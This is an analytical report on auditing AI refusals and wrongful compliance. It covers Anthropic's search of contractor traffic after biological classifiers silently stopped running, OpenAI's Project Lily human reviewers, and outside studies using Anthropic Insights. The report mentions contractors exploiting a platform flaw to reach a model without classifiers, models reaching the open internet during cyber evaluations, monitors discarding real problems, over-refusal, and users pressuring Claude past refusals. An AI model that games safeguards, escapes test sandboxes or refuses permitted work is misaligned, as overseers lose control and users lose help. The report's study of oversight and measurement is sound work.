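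Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had only one or two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times in Williams and colleagues' analysis, although the difference was not statistically significant. An audit of refusals should be less affected, because refusals appear in the reply itself.

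Anyone can use a public dataset to send the same requests to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures, including excessive compliance and badly judged refusals, may drive both rankings. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

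A similar comparison of refusals would let independent experts read the requests and replies. But WildChat's users had agreed to the publication of their chats, so an administrator with an unpatched server would have had good reason not to describe it there. The dataset therefore probably contains few of the detailed professional requests that are hardest to judge.

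## A search of 133 million contractor exchanges, with staff reading the flagged few

Replays and random samples can measure common mistakes, but they will probably miss a single dangerous answer. A developer can look for one by having a model screen every conversation and having people read the few it flags. Anthropic did this in 2026 after discovering that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on part of its traffic for eleven months.

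Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed the gap, which affected contractors rather than customers. The contractors worked on the company's human feedback platforms, where people talk to Claude or rate its answers to help improve Anthropic's models. According to Constantin, about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations, so they could have asked Claude about almost anything.

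This search is still the clearest published example of model screening followed by human reading, because it includes figures ranging from the total to the transcripts that staff read. Anthropic has since run a larger search, which looked for unexpected behavior by models in tests rather than misuse by people. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet.

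### How the classifiers stopped running

Anthropic deliberately exempts some users from these classifiers' restrictions, but the contractors' exemption was an accident. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging on the feedback platforms, so exchanges that should have raised an alarm left no record except the transcripts themselves. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

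A count of blocks on this traffic would have been zero, as it would on a platform with no dangerous requests. A blog post on the disclosure, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends keeping logs running whenever blocking is off. It also recommends regularly testing a filter with something it should catch, and treating a miss as a sign that the filter has failed.

The contractors were not an especially trustworthy group. Outside vendors vetted them, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. In a separate incident, a few contractors broke the rules by using a flaw in a platform to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos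 Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

### From 133 million exchanges to 92 transcripts

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people sent on the platforms during the eleven months, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Constantin's figures break down as follows:

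| Origin of the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, but they found what Anthropic calls a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, whose content could help with legitimate research or with developing a weapon.

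The method kept human reading to fewer than one transcript per million exchanges. A screen that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, the false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues report for Claude's self-assessments, would have produced about 1.3 million false alarms, too many for staff to read.

Sonnet 5 must have used a far stricter standard to flag so few transcripts. A stricter standard usually lowers recall somewhat, and gray-zone requests are the most likely to fall just below it.

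Anthropic could run the search only because it had kept the transcripts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the disclosure, says the company is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who had chosen to have no data kept. If a similar gap affected those customers and Anthropic took eleven months to notice, it could search only the last 30 days of their exchanges.

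### The screen read what people wrote

Constantin says Sonnet 5 screened every "human turn" and doesn't mention the model's replies. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* and ai.rud.is describe a scan of the retained conversations or transcripts but don't specify which side of the exchange Sonnet 5 read.

Screening the human's messages is a sensible place to start, since someone who wants help with a weapon has to ask for something. It also takes less computation, because a model's replies are usually much longer than the messages that prompt them. But a request can look more innocent than the answer. Suppose a contractor pasted a passage from a published virology paper and asked Claude to fill in whatever the paper had left out. A student might write the same message, and only the reply would show whether Claude had supplied something dangerous. Anthropic's newer classifiers for live traffic screen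 both the messages and the replies.

Screening requests also cannot detect wrongful compliance by itself. With the classifiers off, Claude's own refusals were the main protection left, and Claude could have refused a flagged request, answered it vaguely or given detailed help. The staff could presumably see which when they opened a transcript. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says the staff found no misuse in which Claude gave attackers practical help. Nobody has published how Claude responded in the exchanges that Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

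### What the readers could establish

Among the 62 ordinary contractor transcripts, the screen's precision (the share that was truly harmful) was zero if only clear misuse counts, and 8% if the five dual-use conversations count too. Those five would be correct flags by the standard Anthropic set for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, which is meant to trigger on dual-use research.

The 378 red-teaming transcripts are harder to interpret. The flags were reasonable because the contractors were probably asking for harmful material, but asking for it was their job. A contractor who took a red-teaming job to learn about weapons would have produced transcripts much like a colleague's, and Anthropic says that such a job would have given an attacker the access they needed.

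This makes misuse easiest to hide in red-teaming, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if all 30 were innocent, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse, at 95% confidence. That estimate also assumes readers can tell a sincere request from one a contractor imitated for work. Work records might help more than the text, for example by showing whether a contractor kept asking about one pathogen after the assignment had moved to another topic.

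The review also looked for only one of the two kinds of mistake. Anthropic could have run its actual blocking classifiers over the same transcripts, much as in a shadow deployment, and counted the harmless exchanges they would have stopped, but none of the accounts mentions such a test. The result would have applied mainly to contractors, who probably ask about different things than ordinary users do.

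### Reading exchanges that no model flagged

Staff can't directly measure the screen's recall by reading only the transcripts it flagged. If Sonnet 5 had missed 50 serious requests for help with a pathogen, it would still have flagged the same 1,197 transcripts, and staff would still have read the same 92. Neither Constantin nor ai.rud.is mentions an estimate of how many cases the screen missed.

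The simplest way to make such an estimate is to read a random sample of the unflagged exchanges. Suppose staff read 3,000 and found nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all unflagged exchanges were harmful, the chance of that result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. Any higher share would make a clean sample even less likely, so 0.1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at about 3 ÷ *n* when *n* random cases contain no examples.

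A limit of 0.1% allows for as many as 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges. The true number could well be zero, but the sample doesn't rule out many thousands.

Reading more exchanges lowers the limit slowly. To show that there were at most 1,000 harmful exchanges, staff would have to read about 400,000 chosen at random and find none. At a minute each, that would take one person more than three years. To show that there were at most 100, they would have to read about four million. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognize every harmful exchange they see, and few people know enough biology to do that.

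Privacy is a further obstacle outside the contractor platforms. Contractors produced their conversations as part of their work for Anthropic, but customers did not, and nearly every customer in a random sample would have done nothing to justify a stranger reading their messages. Reading only flagged conversations protects these customers' privacy, but it doesn't reveal recall, the share of relevant conversations that get flagged.

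### Reading more of the borderline cases

Staff can learn more from the same amount of reading if they concentrate on exchanges that came close to being flagged. This requires the screening model to give each exchange a score instead of only a yes or no.

Suppose 100,000 of the 133 million unflagged exchanges have borderline scores, and 500 of those are harmful. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain only two or three borderline exchanges and have about a one in 90 chance of including any of the 500 harmful ones. If it did include one, staff would scale up from the sample and estimate 44,000 harmful exchanges, almost 90 times too many.

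Now suppose that staff read 2,000 borderline exchanges and 1,000 of the rest:

| Score | Exchanges | Read | Harmful ones found | Estimated total | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Borderline | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 500 | About 850 |
| Low | 132,900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | About 400,000 |

Staff read one in 50 borderline exchanges, so each one they read represents 50, and the ten they found harmful represent 500. Each low-scoring exchange they read represents 132,900. Without these weights, ten harmful exchanges out of 3,000 would give an estimate of 443,000 across all traffic, because borderline exchanges make up a much larger share of the sample than of the traffic.

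The estimate is much better than before, but with only 1,000 readings in the low-scoring group, the worst-case upper limit is three times the limit from the simple random sample. Weighted sampling helps when most of the missed cases have borderline scores, but it does little to find requests that the model wrongly gave a low score, such as one in a private code or one that looks like routine coursework.

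Anthropic already samples unevenly when it monitors how its own staff use Claude. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. A problem found in the 25% sample would represent four in the full traffic, and one found in the 0.2% sample would represent 500. According to the same site, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

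### Testing the screen on known cases

A measured recall would have made the contractor review much more informative than random reading could. Suppose the screen catches each harmful transcript with probability *r*, independently of the others. If there are *H* harmful transcripts, it misses all of them with probability

(1 − *r*)^*H*

With a recall of 78%, the search would have less than a 5% chance of missing both of two cases of misuse, so finding none among the flagged transcripts would be good evidence that there was at most one. With a recall of 50%, the search could have missed as many as four cases, and with a recall of 10%, as many as 28. Even 28 is far fewer than the 133,000 cases that could not be ruled out by finding no misuse in a random sample of 3,000 exchanges.

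Anthropic could use the red-teaming exercises as test cases. If it knows which contractors were told to ask for help with biological weapons, it can count how many of their transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged. If 378 flagged transcripts came from 500 that contained a harmful request, recall would be about 76%, but if they came from 5,000, it would be under 8%. Constantin gives no total for the red-teaming transcripts, so the published figures are consistent with either rate.

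Recall on red-teaming might not match recall on real misuse. Some red-teamers ask bluntly, which makes them easy to catch, while others spend days inventing disguises that an ordinary criminal wouldn't think of. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because if Sonnet 5 can't recognize a particular disguise, it may miss every transcript that uses it.

Anthropic does test other monitors for missed cases, including the system that monitors internal use of Claude, as the blogger thezvi describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That system's second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 so that people have a manageable number of cases to read, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real problems. A screen that reduces 133 million exchanges to 62 ordinary transcripts could miss real problems in a similar way.

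### How Anthropic judged the risk

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the explanation on ai.rud.is, serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

This argument is a useful addition to the search because it doesn't depend on the screen's recall. But short conversations can still add up. The average contractor produced about 2,700 exchanges over the eleven months, and some must have produced many more. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defends longer data retention elsewhere in the same *Risk Report* by arguing that weapons development may show up only across many requests that each look harmless. A search that flags transcripts one at a time is poorly suited to finding that pattern. Grouping them by contractor would work better, but it's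 unclear from the accounts whether Anthropic did so.

thezvi also doubts that help has to be sustained. Someone who is already capable may be stuck on one or two specific problems, and a single good answer could solve them. If so, the shortness of the conversations is less comforting, and the recall of the screen matters more.

The lack of clear misuse among contractors is also weak evidence about how customers behave. Contractors used accounts supplied for paid work, and some may have expected Anthropic to read what they wrote. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories.

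The discovery changed Anthropic's view of its earlier safety claims. Its previous risk report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has retroactively raised its February risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Constantin says the rating went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right worry, because an attacker may find it easier to bypass the classifiers than to trick them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an outside review of the *Risk Report*, had not done so when the company published it.

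## Project Lily: contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

Anthropic's staff read only 92 of the transcripts from its search of contractor traffic. OpenAI uses human readers far more routinely, and on ordinary users' conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, revealed that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts, and spoke with a person who works on the prompts.

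Project Lily is meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, for example by making them less flattering. It is not an audit of refusals, but an audit that relied on human readers would have many of the same problems.

### What the contractors see

Contractors sometimes read whole conversations, though without the username. A model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. OpenAI also acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. This happens especially in shorter conversations, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

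Even a very good filter would let a lot through. Suppose it removes 99% of identifying details and a typical conversation contains five. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one detail survives is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

A contractor who read 60 such conversations a day would see about three with an identifying detail in them.

The filter's weakness with short conversations matters for an audit of over-refusals. *RAW* found that users often leave after a refusal, so many of the conversations the audit needs would be short.

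Contractors also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. Constantin says the summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live, and Tech Times UK also lists hobbies and background. A town, a job and an unusual hobby could together identify someone whose name the filter had removed.

It is unclear how OpenAI chooses the conversations. *ChatGPT-Daten* (2026), an article from the German IT company ctsd, notes that OpenAI has published no detailed information on the program's scope, its anonymization methods or the contractors' terms. An auditor would need to know how the conversations were chosen, because favoring those in which users complained would make ChatGPT look worse than it is.

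### Whether the scoring guides cover refusals

The contractors score replies on a seven-point scale, according to ctsd. They check whether ChatGPT answered the prompt, and look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stilted "AI-speak". The guides also forbid ChatGPT from posing as a person, so it may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like" or a remark that begins "as a chef". Tech Times UK reports that contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy.

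None of the reported criteria covers unwarranted refusals or overly permissive answers, and no definition of either is public. OpenAI may assess these elsewhere. Project Lily is separate from the safety teams that look for threats and self-harm, and the reporting does not describe how those teams score refusals.

The closest criterion is whether ChatGPT answered the prompt, but it doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. If the system administrator asks how attackers exploit the flaw in her web server and ChatGPT refuses, the reply fails, as it should. But if a criminal asks for finished attack code and ChatGPT refuses, that reply also fails if the contractor applies the criterion literally. If ChatGPT instead writes the code, politely and without emojis, the reply could get a high score.

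An auditor could still pull out the low-scoring replies that failed to answer and have someone judge each one. This might find many over-refusals, but it would find little wrongful compliance, because contractors have no reason to mark down a harmful answer that is clear and well written.

To measure both errors, contractors would need to judge whether ChatGPT held anything back and whether it should have. The guides would need detailed instructions for the second judgment, with examples of borderline requests. Contractors already struggle with simpler rules, and one told 404 Media that the guidelines keep changing and often conflict, according to Tech Times UK.

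### What a reader can add to a summary

A system like Clio might summarize the administrator's conversation as a request to explain how attackers exploit a published flaw. Someone reading the chat might also see her say that the server is hers, that the patch breaks another program, and that she needs to know whether patching can wait until Monday. Those remarks don't prove that she is honest, but they make a defensive purpose more plausible, and a short summary could easily leave them out.

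The exact wording of the reply matters even more. An explanation of the flaw and a working exploit may differ by only a few lines of code, and a summary could describe both as technical guidance. A reader can check those lines and see whether ChatGPT told the user it was leaving something out. A reader would also notice if ChatGPT lectured the administrator about hacking before answering in full, which a count of refusals would not record.

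If the memory summary shows that the user has spent months asking about server maintenance, it may be the best available evidence that she is an administrator. An auditor also needs to see what information ChatGPT had about her when it replied, or its decision may look stranger than it was. But the summary reveals far more about her than one question would, including details she may have shared in conversations unrelated to the server.

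Reading the full text helps only if the reader understands it. A contractor who spots condescension well may not know whether code would work against a real server. An audit of gray-zone answers would therefore need security specialists, biologists and other experts, who are scarcer and probably more expensive.

Project Lily reportedly pays contractors more than $50 an hour. At one minute per conversation, reading 100,000 conversations would cost at least $83,000 in pay, about 1,700 times the $48.81 that Anthropic estimated in 2024 for running Clio on the same number.

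### How reliable the readers are

Researchers often judge automated ratings against human ones, so the quality of the human ratings matters. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a follow-up published on September 22. Some of these projects can involve more than ten thousand people. All three contractors said reviewers may not use AI in their work. Two said people had lost their jobs for doing so, and one of them estimated that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

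Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously quick completion. They aren't allowed to use AI either, including detection tools, which their instructions call unreliable. The instructions also tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and not to tell the people they check which signs pointed to AI. Mercor, a company that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

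If a contractor secretly uses AI to rate a conversation, the rating is no longer an independent check on a model's judgment, which defeats much of the purpose of human review. Pasting the conversation into an outside service would also give the user's words to another company.

A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either choose between responses at random or deliberately pick the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others rate the same kind of material. That may be true when a company averages ratings to compare two styles of writing, but it is much less true when the company is looking for something rare.

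Suppose ChatGPT wrongly refuses in 1% of conversations and contractors mark each conversation as a wrongful refusal or not. If 95% of the marks are careful and correct and the other 5% are coin flips, the measured rate of wrongful refusals is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.5%

The coin flips more than triple the apparent rate, and about 72% of the reported cases are false alarms. If the company gave each conversation to two contractors and counted only the cases that both reported, the rate would fall back to about 1%, but twice as many strangers would read each conversation.

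A second reader helps less with the hardest requests. Two careful people may disagree about whether ChatGPT should explain a flaw that became public yesterday, and counting only the cases where they agree would drop the conversations that most need discussion. It would be better to send disagreements to a specialist.

The work can also wear people down. A Project Lily contractor called it "very rote", and a contractor who admitted using AI and lost their job told Cox that they had "felt no joy in the work". The contractor who sabotaged ratings had felt guilty about this kind of work at first. These complaints are about tedium and guilt rather than disturbing material, so an audit of wrongful compliance, which would expose readers to such material, would probably be harder on them.

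### Consent and the opt-out

OpenAI may use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. An opt-out protects only people who know about it and understand what it covers. Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that humans read their chats, and the person answered "No".

Users have a lot to lose from that misunderstanding. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Yet nearly half said they had discussed health with a chatbot, and more than a third said they had discussed personal finances.

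Deleting a chat later may not help much. *你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！官方承认 删了也没用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the chat may already be in an anonymized dataset by then.

The opt-out probably makes security professionals even scarcer in the conversations available for an audit, because people who handle confidential systems have more reason than most to use it. Asking for explicit consent would be fairer to users but could worsen this bias, because even fewer security professionals would probably agree.

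Other developers have people read chats too, and Cornelißen, in an article on the German site KIberblick, stresses that human rating is a standard part of training language models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, adds that nobody hacked OpenAI and no access control failed. What was new, in this view, was the size of the program and its use of real users' chats. Constantin and Tech Times UK describe the companies' positions as follows:

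| Company | Position on people reading users' chats |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A limited number of authorized staff and trusted service providers may access content for specific purposes, including improving models. Users can opt out of having their chats used for improvement. |
| Anthropic | People review chats to improve models if the user has switched the setting on. Anthropic removes account identifiers first. |
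| Google | A notice in Gemini tells users that humans review some saved chats. |

Whether users must opt in or opt out probably matters more to them than the wording of the notices, since many people never change a default setting. These positions mainly concern improving models. They do not cover what must happen before an employee may open a chat that a safety system has flagged, the rule that would matter most in an audit of wrongful compliance.

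### The legal objection in Europe

Constantin argues that OpenAI's privacy filter doesn't answer the legal objection just because contractors who can't tell who wrote a chat may not be handling personal data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organization's duty to inform people applies before it passes their data to anyone else. The court judges whether the data are personal from the point of view of the organization that collected them, not the recipient's.

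On this reading, OpenAI had to tell European users about the contractors when it collected their conversations, however well it later removed the users' names. The argument is strong on who has the duty and when it applies, but whether OpenAI met that duty depends on what it told users and how clearly.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. OpenAI did not reply before publication and later pointed to a help page. 凤凰网 reports that the page was at least two years old, and that OpenAI then updated it without mentioning human review. But the policy that Tech Times UK describes mentions access by authorized personnel and service providers, so OpenAI can argue that it disclosed the practice in general terms. A regulator would have to decide whether an ordinary user would understand from those words that a contractor might read a conversation about their health.

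Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two American users made a similar complaint in a proposed class action filed in September. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

European law may also become more favorable to AI companies. *AI*, an article by the privacy campaign group noyb, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland's presidency of the EU Council. In noyb's reading, the proposal would put AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights.

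## Anthropic Insights: outside researchers question Claude conversations

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot program in which outside researchers chose the questions to study but read no conversations. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, read users' conversations but have no say in what the company investigates. The outside researchers used Anthropic Insights, a system formerly called Clio that summarizes and clusters conversations. Anthropic believes the pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

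The three studies are the best available guide to how outsiders could audit refusals, though none of them did so. Anthropic also published detailed advice on how such results can mislead.

### How the pilot worked

Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people collaborate with Claude, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time coding agents save. According to Anthropic's appendix, the company chose groups it already knew and trusted to cope with the imperfections of a pilot.

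Each group wrote a set of questions, called facets, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford used Claude.ai conversations, and METR used Claude Code sessions. The groups received only categories, counts and written descriptions of clusters.

All the conversations came from consumer accounts, so the work of many security professionals was probably missing, as it was from the 2024 results. They also predate the June release of Claude Fable 5, so they cannot show how its broad biology blocks affected users.

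Anthropic's staff helped the groups adapt their questions for the tool, and its legal and privacy teams approved the final versions. After each run, staff checked every cluster description by hand before handing over the results. The groups then had about 60 days to write up their findings. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Outside those grounds, the groups could publish whatever they found, including results that would embarrass the company, such as evidence that Claude refuses too often. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method.

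Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy software, points out that Anthropic still chose the participants, paid for and ran the analyses, and reviewed the outputs. A group that got an implausible refusal rate could not have read any of the conversations to find out why.

### Why questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude

Anthropic's own researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this with Claude conversations, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations.

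WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Claude answered them about its own users' conversations. Anthropic also removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions.

A question about refusals could easily fail in the same way. WildChat's conversations are with older versions of ChatGPT, whose refusals may differ from Claude's. Shao and colleagues, the Stanford group, reproduce examples from WildChat. In one, a user asks whether some song lyrics are any good, and ChatGPT replies that it has no personal opinions but then praises the imagery. In another, it says it has no access to design tools but then gives step-by-step guidance.

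An auditor would have to decide whether either reply is a refusal. A question tuned on stock phrases like these might also miss a reply in which Claude pleasantly explains the web server flaw but leaves out the part the administrator needed.

### What the studies found about refusals

Oxford's early results include the pilot's most direct finding on refusals. When Claude refused or disagreed, users tended to push back.

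This does not show that the refusals were wrong. The administrator might push back by explaining that the server is hers, but a criminal could falsely claim the same thing. The result also combines refusals with disagreements, so it could include someone who argued with Claude about a historical date. It does not establish whether the pushback came before or after Claude's refusal or disagreement, because a user who keeps insisting on a false claim may cause Claude to disagree.

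Pushback could still help an auditor find cases worth examining, but a search for it would miss the people who left after a refusal.

Stanford's questions were less direct about refusals. Shao and colleagues published the wording of the 15 facets they developed, and none covers whether Claude refused. The closest are four about "friction", which they define as anything that slows a user's progress toward a goal. Claude found friction in 49.7% of the conversations, but most of it was unrelated to refusals.

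Captain Compliance lists refusals among the causes of friction that began with the model, which was 38.6% of the total. Shao and colleagues name only two such causes, capability limitations (28.5%) and hallucination, or invented information (8.3%). The remaining 1.8% of conversations with friction is about 2,200 conversations, or 0.9% of the whole sample. Even if all of these were refusals, 0.9% would not be a refusal rate. Claude may have classified other refusals as capability limitations, because a reply that begins "I can't help with that" doesn't always show whether the model is unable or unwilling.

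The friction facets are even less suited to finding wrongful compliance. If a criminal asks for attack code and gets it at once, nothing has slowed the criminal down, so there is no friction to record.

The facet that classifies friction as productive or unproductive has a related problem because it is also defined from the user's point of view. Friction is productive if it leads to progress or better output, and unproductive if the issue remains unresolved. The friction would probably count as unproductive if Claude correctly refuses to write the attack code and the criminal gives up, but it might count as productive if the criminal rewords the request and Claude then writes the code.

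### Questions that presuppose a fault

Anthropic's guidance for the outside groups first addresses questions that force Claude to make a judgment. If a researcher asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one even when it behaved well. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about every user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down.

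Suppose an auditor asks of each conversation in a sample of 250,000, "What did the assistant get wrong in deciding whether to help?" The wording implies that every conversation contains a mistake, but in this sample Claude wrongly refused 2,500 requests and made no mistake in the other 247,500. If Claude answers "it was too cautious" for all 2,500 wrongful refusals and for 5% of the other conversations, the auditor will get about 14,900 reports of excessive caution, and about five in six will be false.

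Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. An auditor could ask whether Claude declined any part of the request and then, only for conversations where it did, ask what it declined.

Shao and colleagues similarly used a yes-or-no question to screen out conversations without friction, and allowed Claude to answer "No friction detected" to the next question. But they also started Claude's answer with "The friction occurs when", which is awkward to continue with a denial. They therefore had to rely mostly on the screening question to exclude conversations without friction.

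### Descriptions that assume the worst

Cluster descriptions can make ordinary conversations sound alarming. Anthropic says this is partly because it instructs Claude that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". This instruction helps the company find real harm but also produces more false alarms. Claude also tends to name a problem, however minor, when asked to describe harms. In Anthropic's examples, Claude may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

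This bias skews an audit of refusals, because alarming titles tend to hide over-refusals and exaggerate wrongful compliance. Suppose Claude answered 700 of 1,000 questions about the web server flaw and refused 300. The 300 refusals look like mistakes if the cluster is titled "Explain a published web server flaw", but the 700 answers look like the mistakes if it is titled "Help users exploit vulnerable servers".

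One of Stanford's clusters, titled "Escalates pressure to bypass refusals", may illustrate the problem. Its description mentions urgency, emotional stakes, social pressure and "authority reframing". Some users in this cluster were probably trying to manipulate Claude. But if Claude refused the administrator and she replied that she was responsible for the server and had to secure it that night, her reply would also contain urgency and a claim of authority. Readers can't tell from the description which users were like her and which were manipulators, or how often the pressure worked.

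Anthropic advises using such clusters to learn what kinds of problems can occur, and warns against using them for strong claims about how common the problems are.

### Clusters that change from one run to the next

Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters. Claude may describe similar behavior in different words, which can split one topic across several clusters. The software may also combine several small topics into one cluster. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release on their own, so a published cluster may contain unrelated activities.

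This makes it risky to track a cluster's refusal rate over time. Suppose Claude refuses 4% of 900 requests to explain the flaw and 90% of 100 requests for attack code. In the first run, all 1,000 requests are in one cluster about web server flaws, with a refusal rate of 12.6%. In the second, the requests for attack code form their own cluster, and the original cluster's refusal rate is 4%. An auditor could conclude that Claude had become much more willing to help, although none of its decisions had changed.

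Each conversation also goes into only one cluster for each open-ended question. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, which would be about 25,000 in a sample of this size. If Claude helps the administrator with routine maintenance and then refuses to answer her question about the flaw, the refusal may be counted under maintenance.

### Counting refusals with fixed categories

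To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends questions with a fixed set of answers. Open-ended clusters can then show what each category contains. A question about Claude's response to a request might offer these answers:

- It answered in full.
- It answered in part and told the user it was leaving something out.
- It answered in part without telling the user.
- It declined.
- There was no request to answer or decline.

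These categories would keep partial answers separate from refusals, and the last would avoid forcing a judgment. They would probably work better than asking Claude to rate its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Shao and colleagues had to expand three of their scales from five points to six to discourage Claude from defaulting to the middle score.

The Stanford data came with tables showing how the answers to each question varied with the answers to others. If the questions included one about refusals, such tables could break down refusals by subject. The data also recorded which version of Claude was used, but a difference between versions might reflect differences between the people who chose them. Replaying the same requests on each version avoids this problem.

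A breakdown by task importance could be especially useful, because an auditor could check whether Claude was declining the work that users most needed to get right. Shao and colleagues rated tasks by what would happen if they went wrong, and their examples of high-stakes tasks include a security patch for a public-facing system. However, the rating doesn't measure how much damage a dishonest user could do with the answer.

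To protect privacy, Anthropic suppresses any combination of categories with too few users, which limits how detailed these breakdowns can be. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns web server flaws, and Claude refuses 8% of them. A sample of 250,000 would contain 250 such conversations and 20 refusals, from at most 20 users. If the minimum were 50 users, the auditor would not see the refusal figure, although they might be able to work it out by subtracting the other categories from the total.

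After an outside privacy audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. That would protect users better but make small groups of mistaken refusals harder to find. Auditors could compensate by using a larger sample or one limited to the subject they want to study.

### Questions about Claude's behavior remain unvalidated

The 2024 accuracy figures for Clio, such as the 94% Tamkin and colleagues reported for artificial conversations, measure only how well it identifies topics. Anthropic warns against citing them for questions that require Claude to judge a model's behavior or a user's emotions.

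The 94% does not apply to detecting refusals, because refusing is something Claude does, not a topic of conversation. A system could sort conversations into "cybersecurity" and "cooking" almost perfectly and still be poor at recognizing a partial refusal. Determining whether Claude should have refused is even harder, because it also requires judging the request.

Shao and colleagues checked each question on ten random WildChat conversations, which would be too few for a question about refusals. If models refused 2% of requests, ten random conversations would have an 82% chance of containing no refusals, and Claude could then score 100% by always answering "no". A useful test would need many known refusals, along with partial answers and replies that only sound like refusals.

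Shao and colleagues also ran their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread over the available categories. They measured this with normalized entropy:

−(Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*) ÷ log *K*

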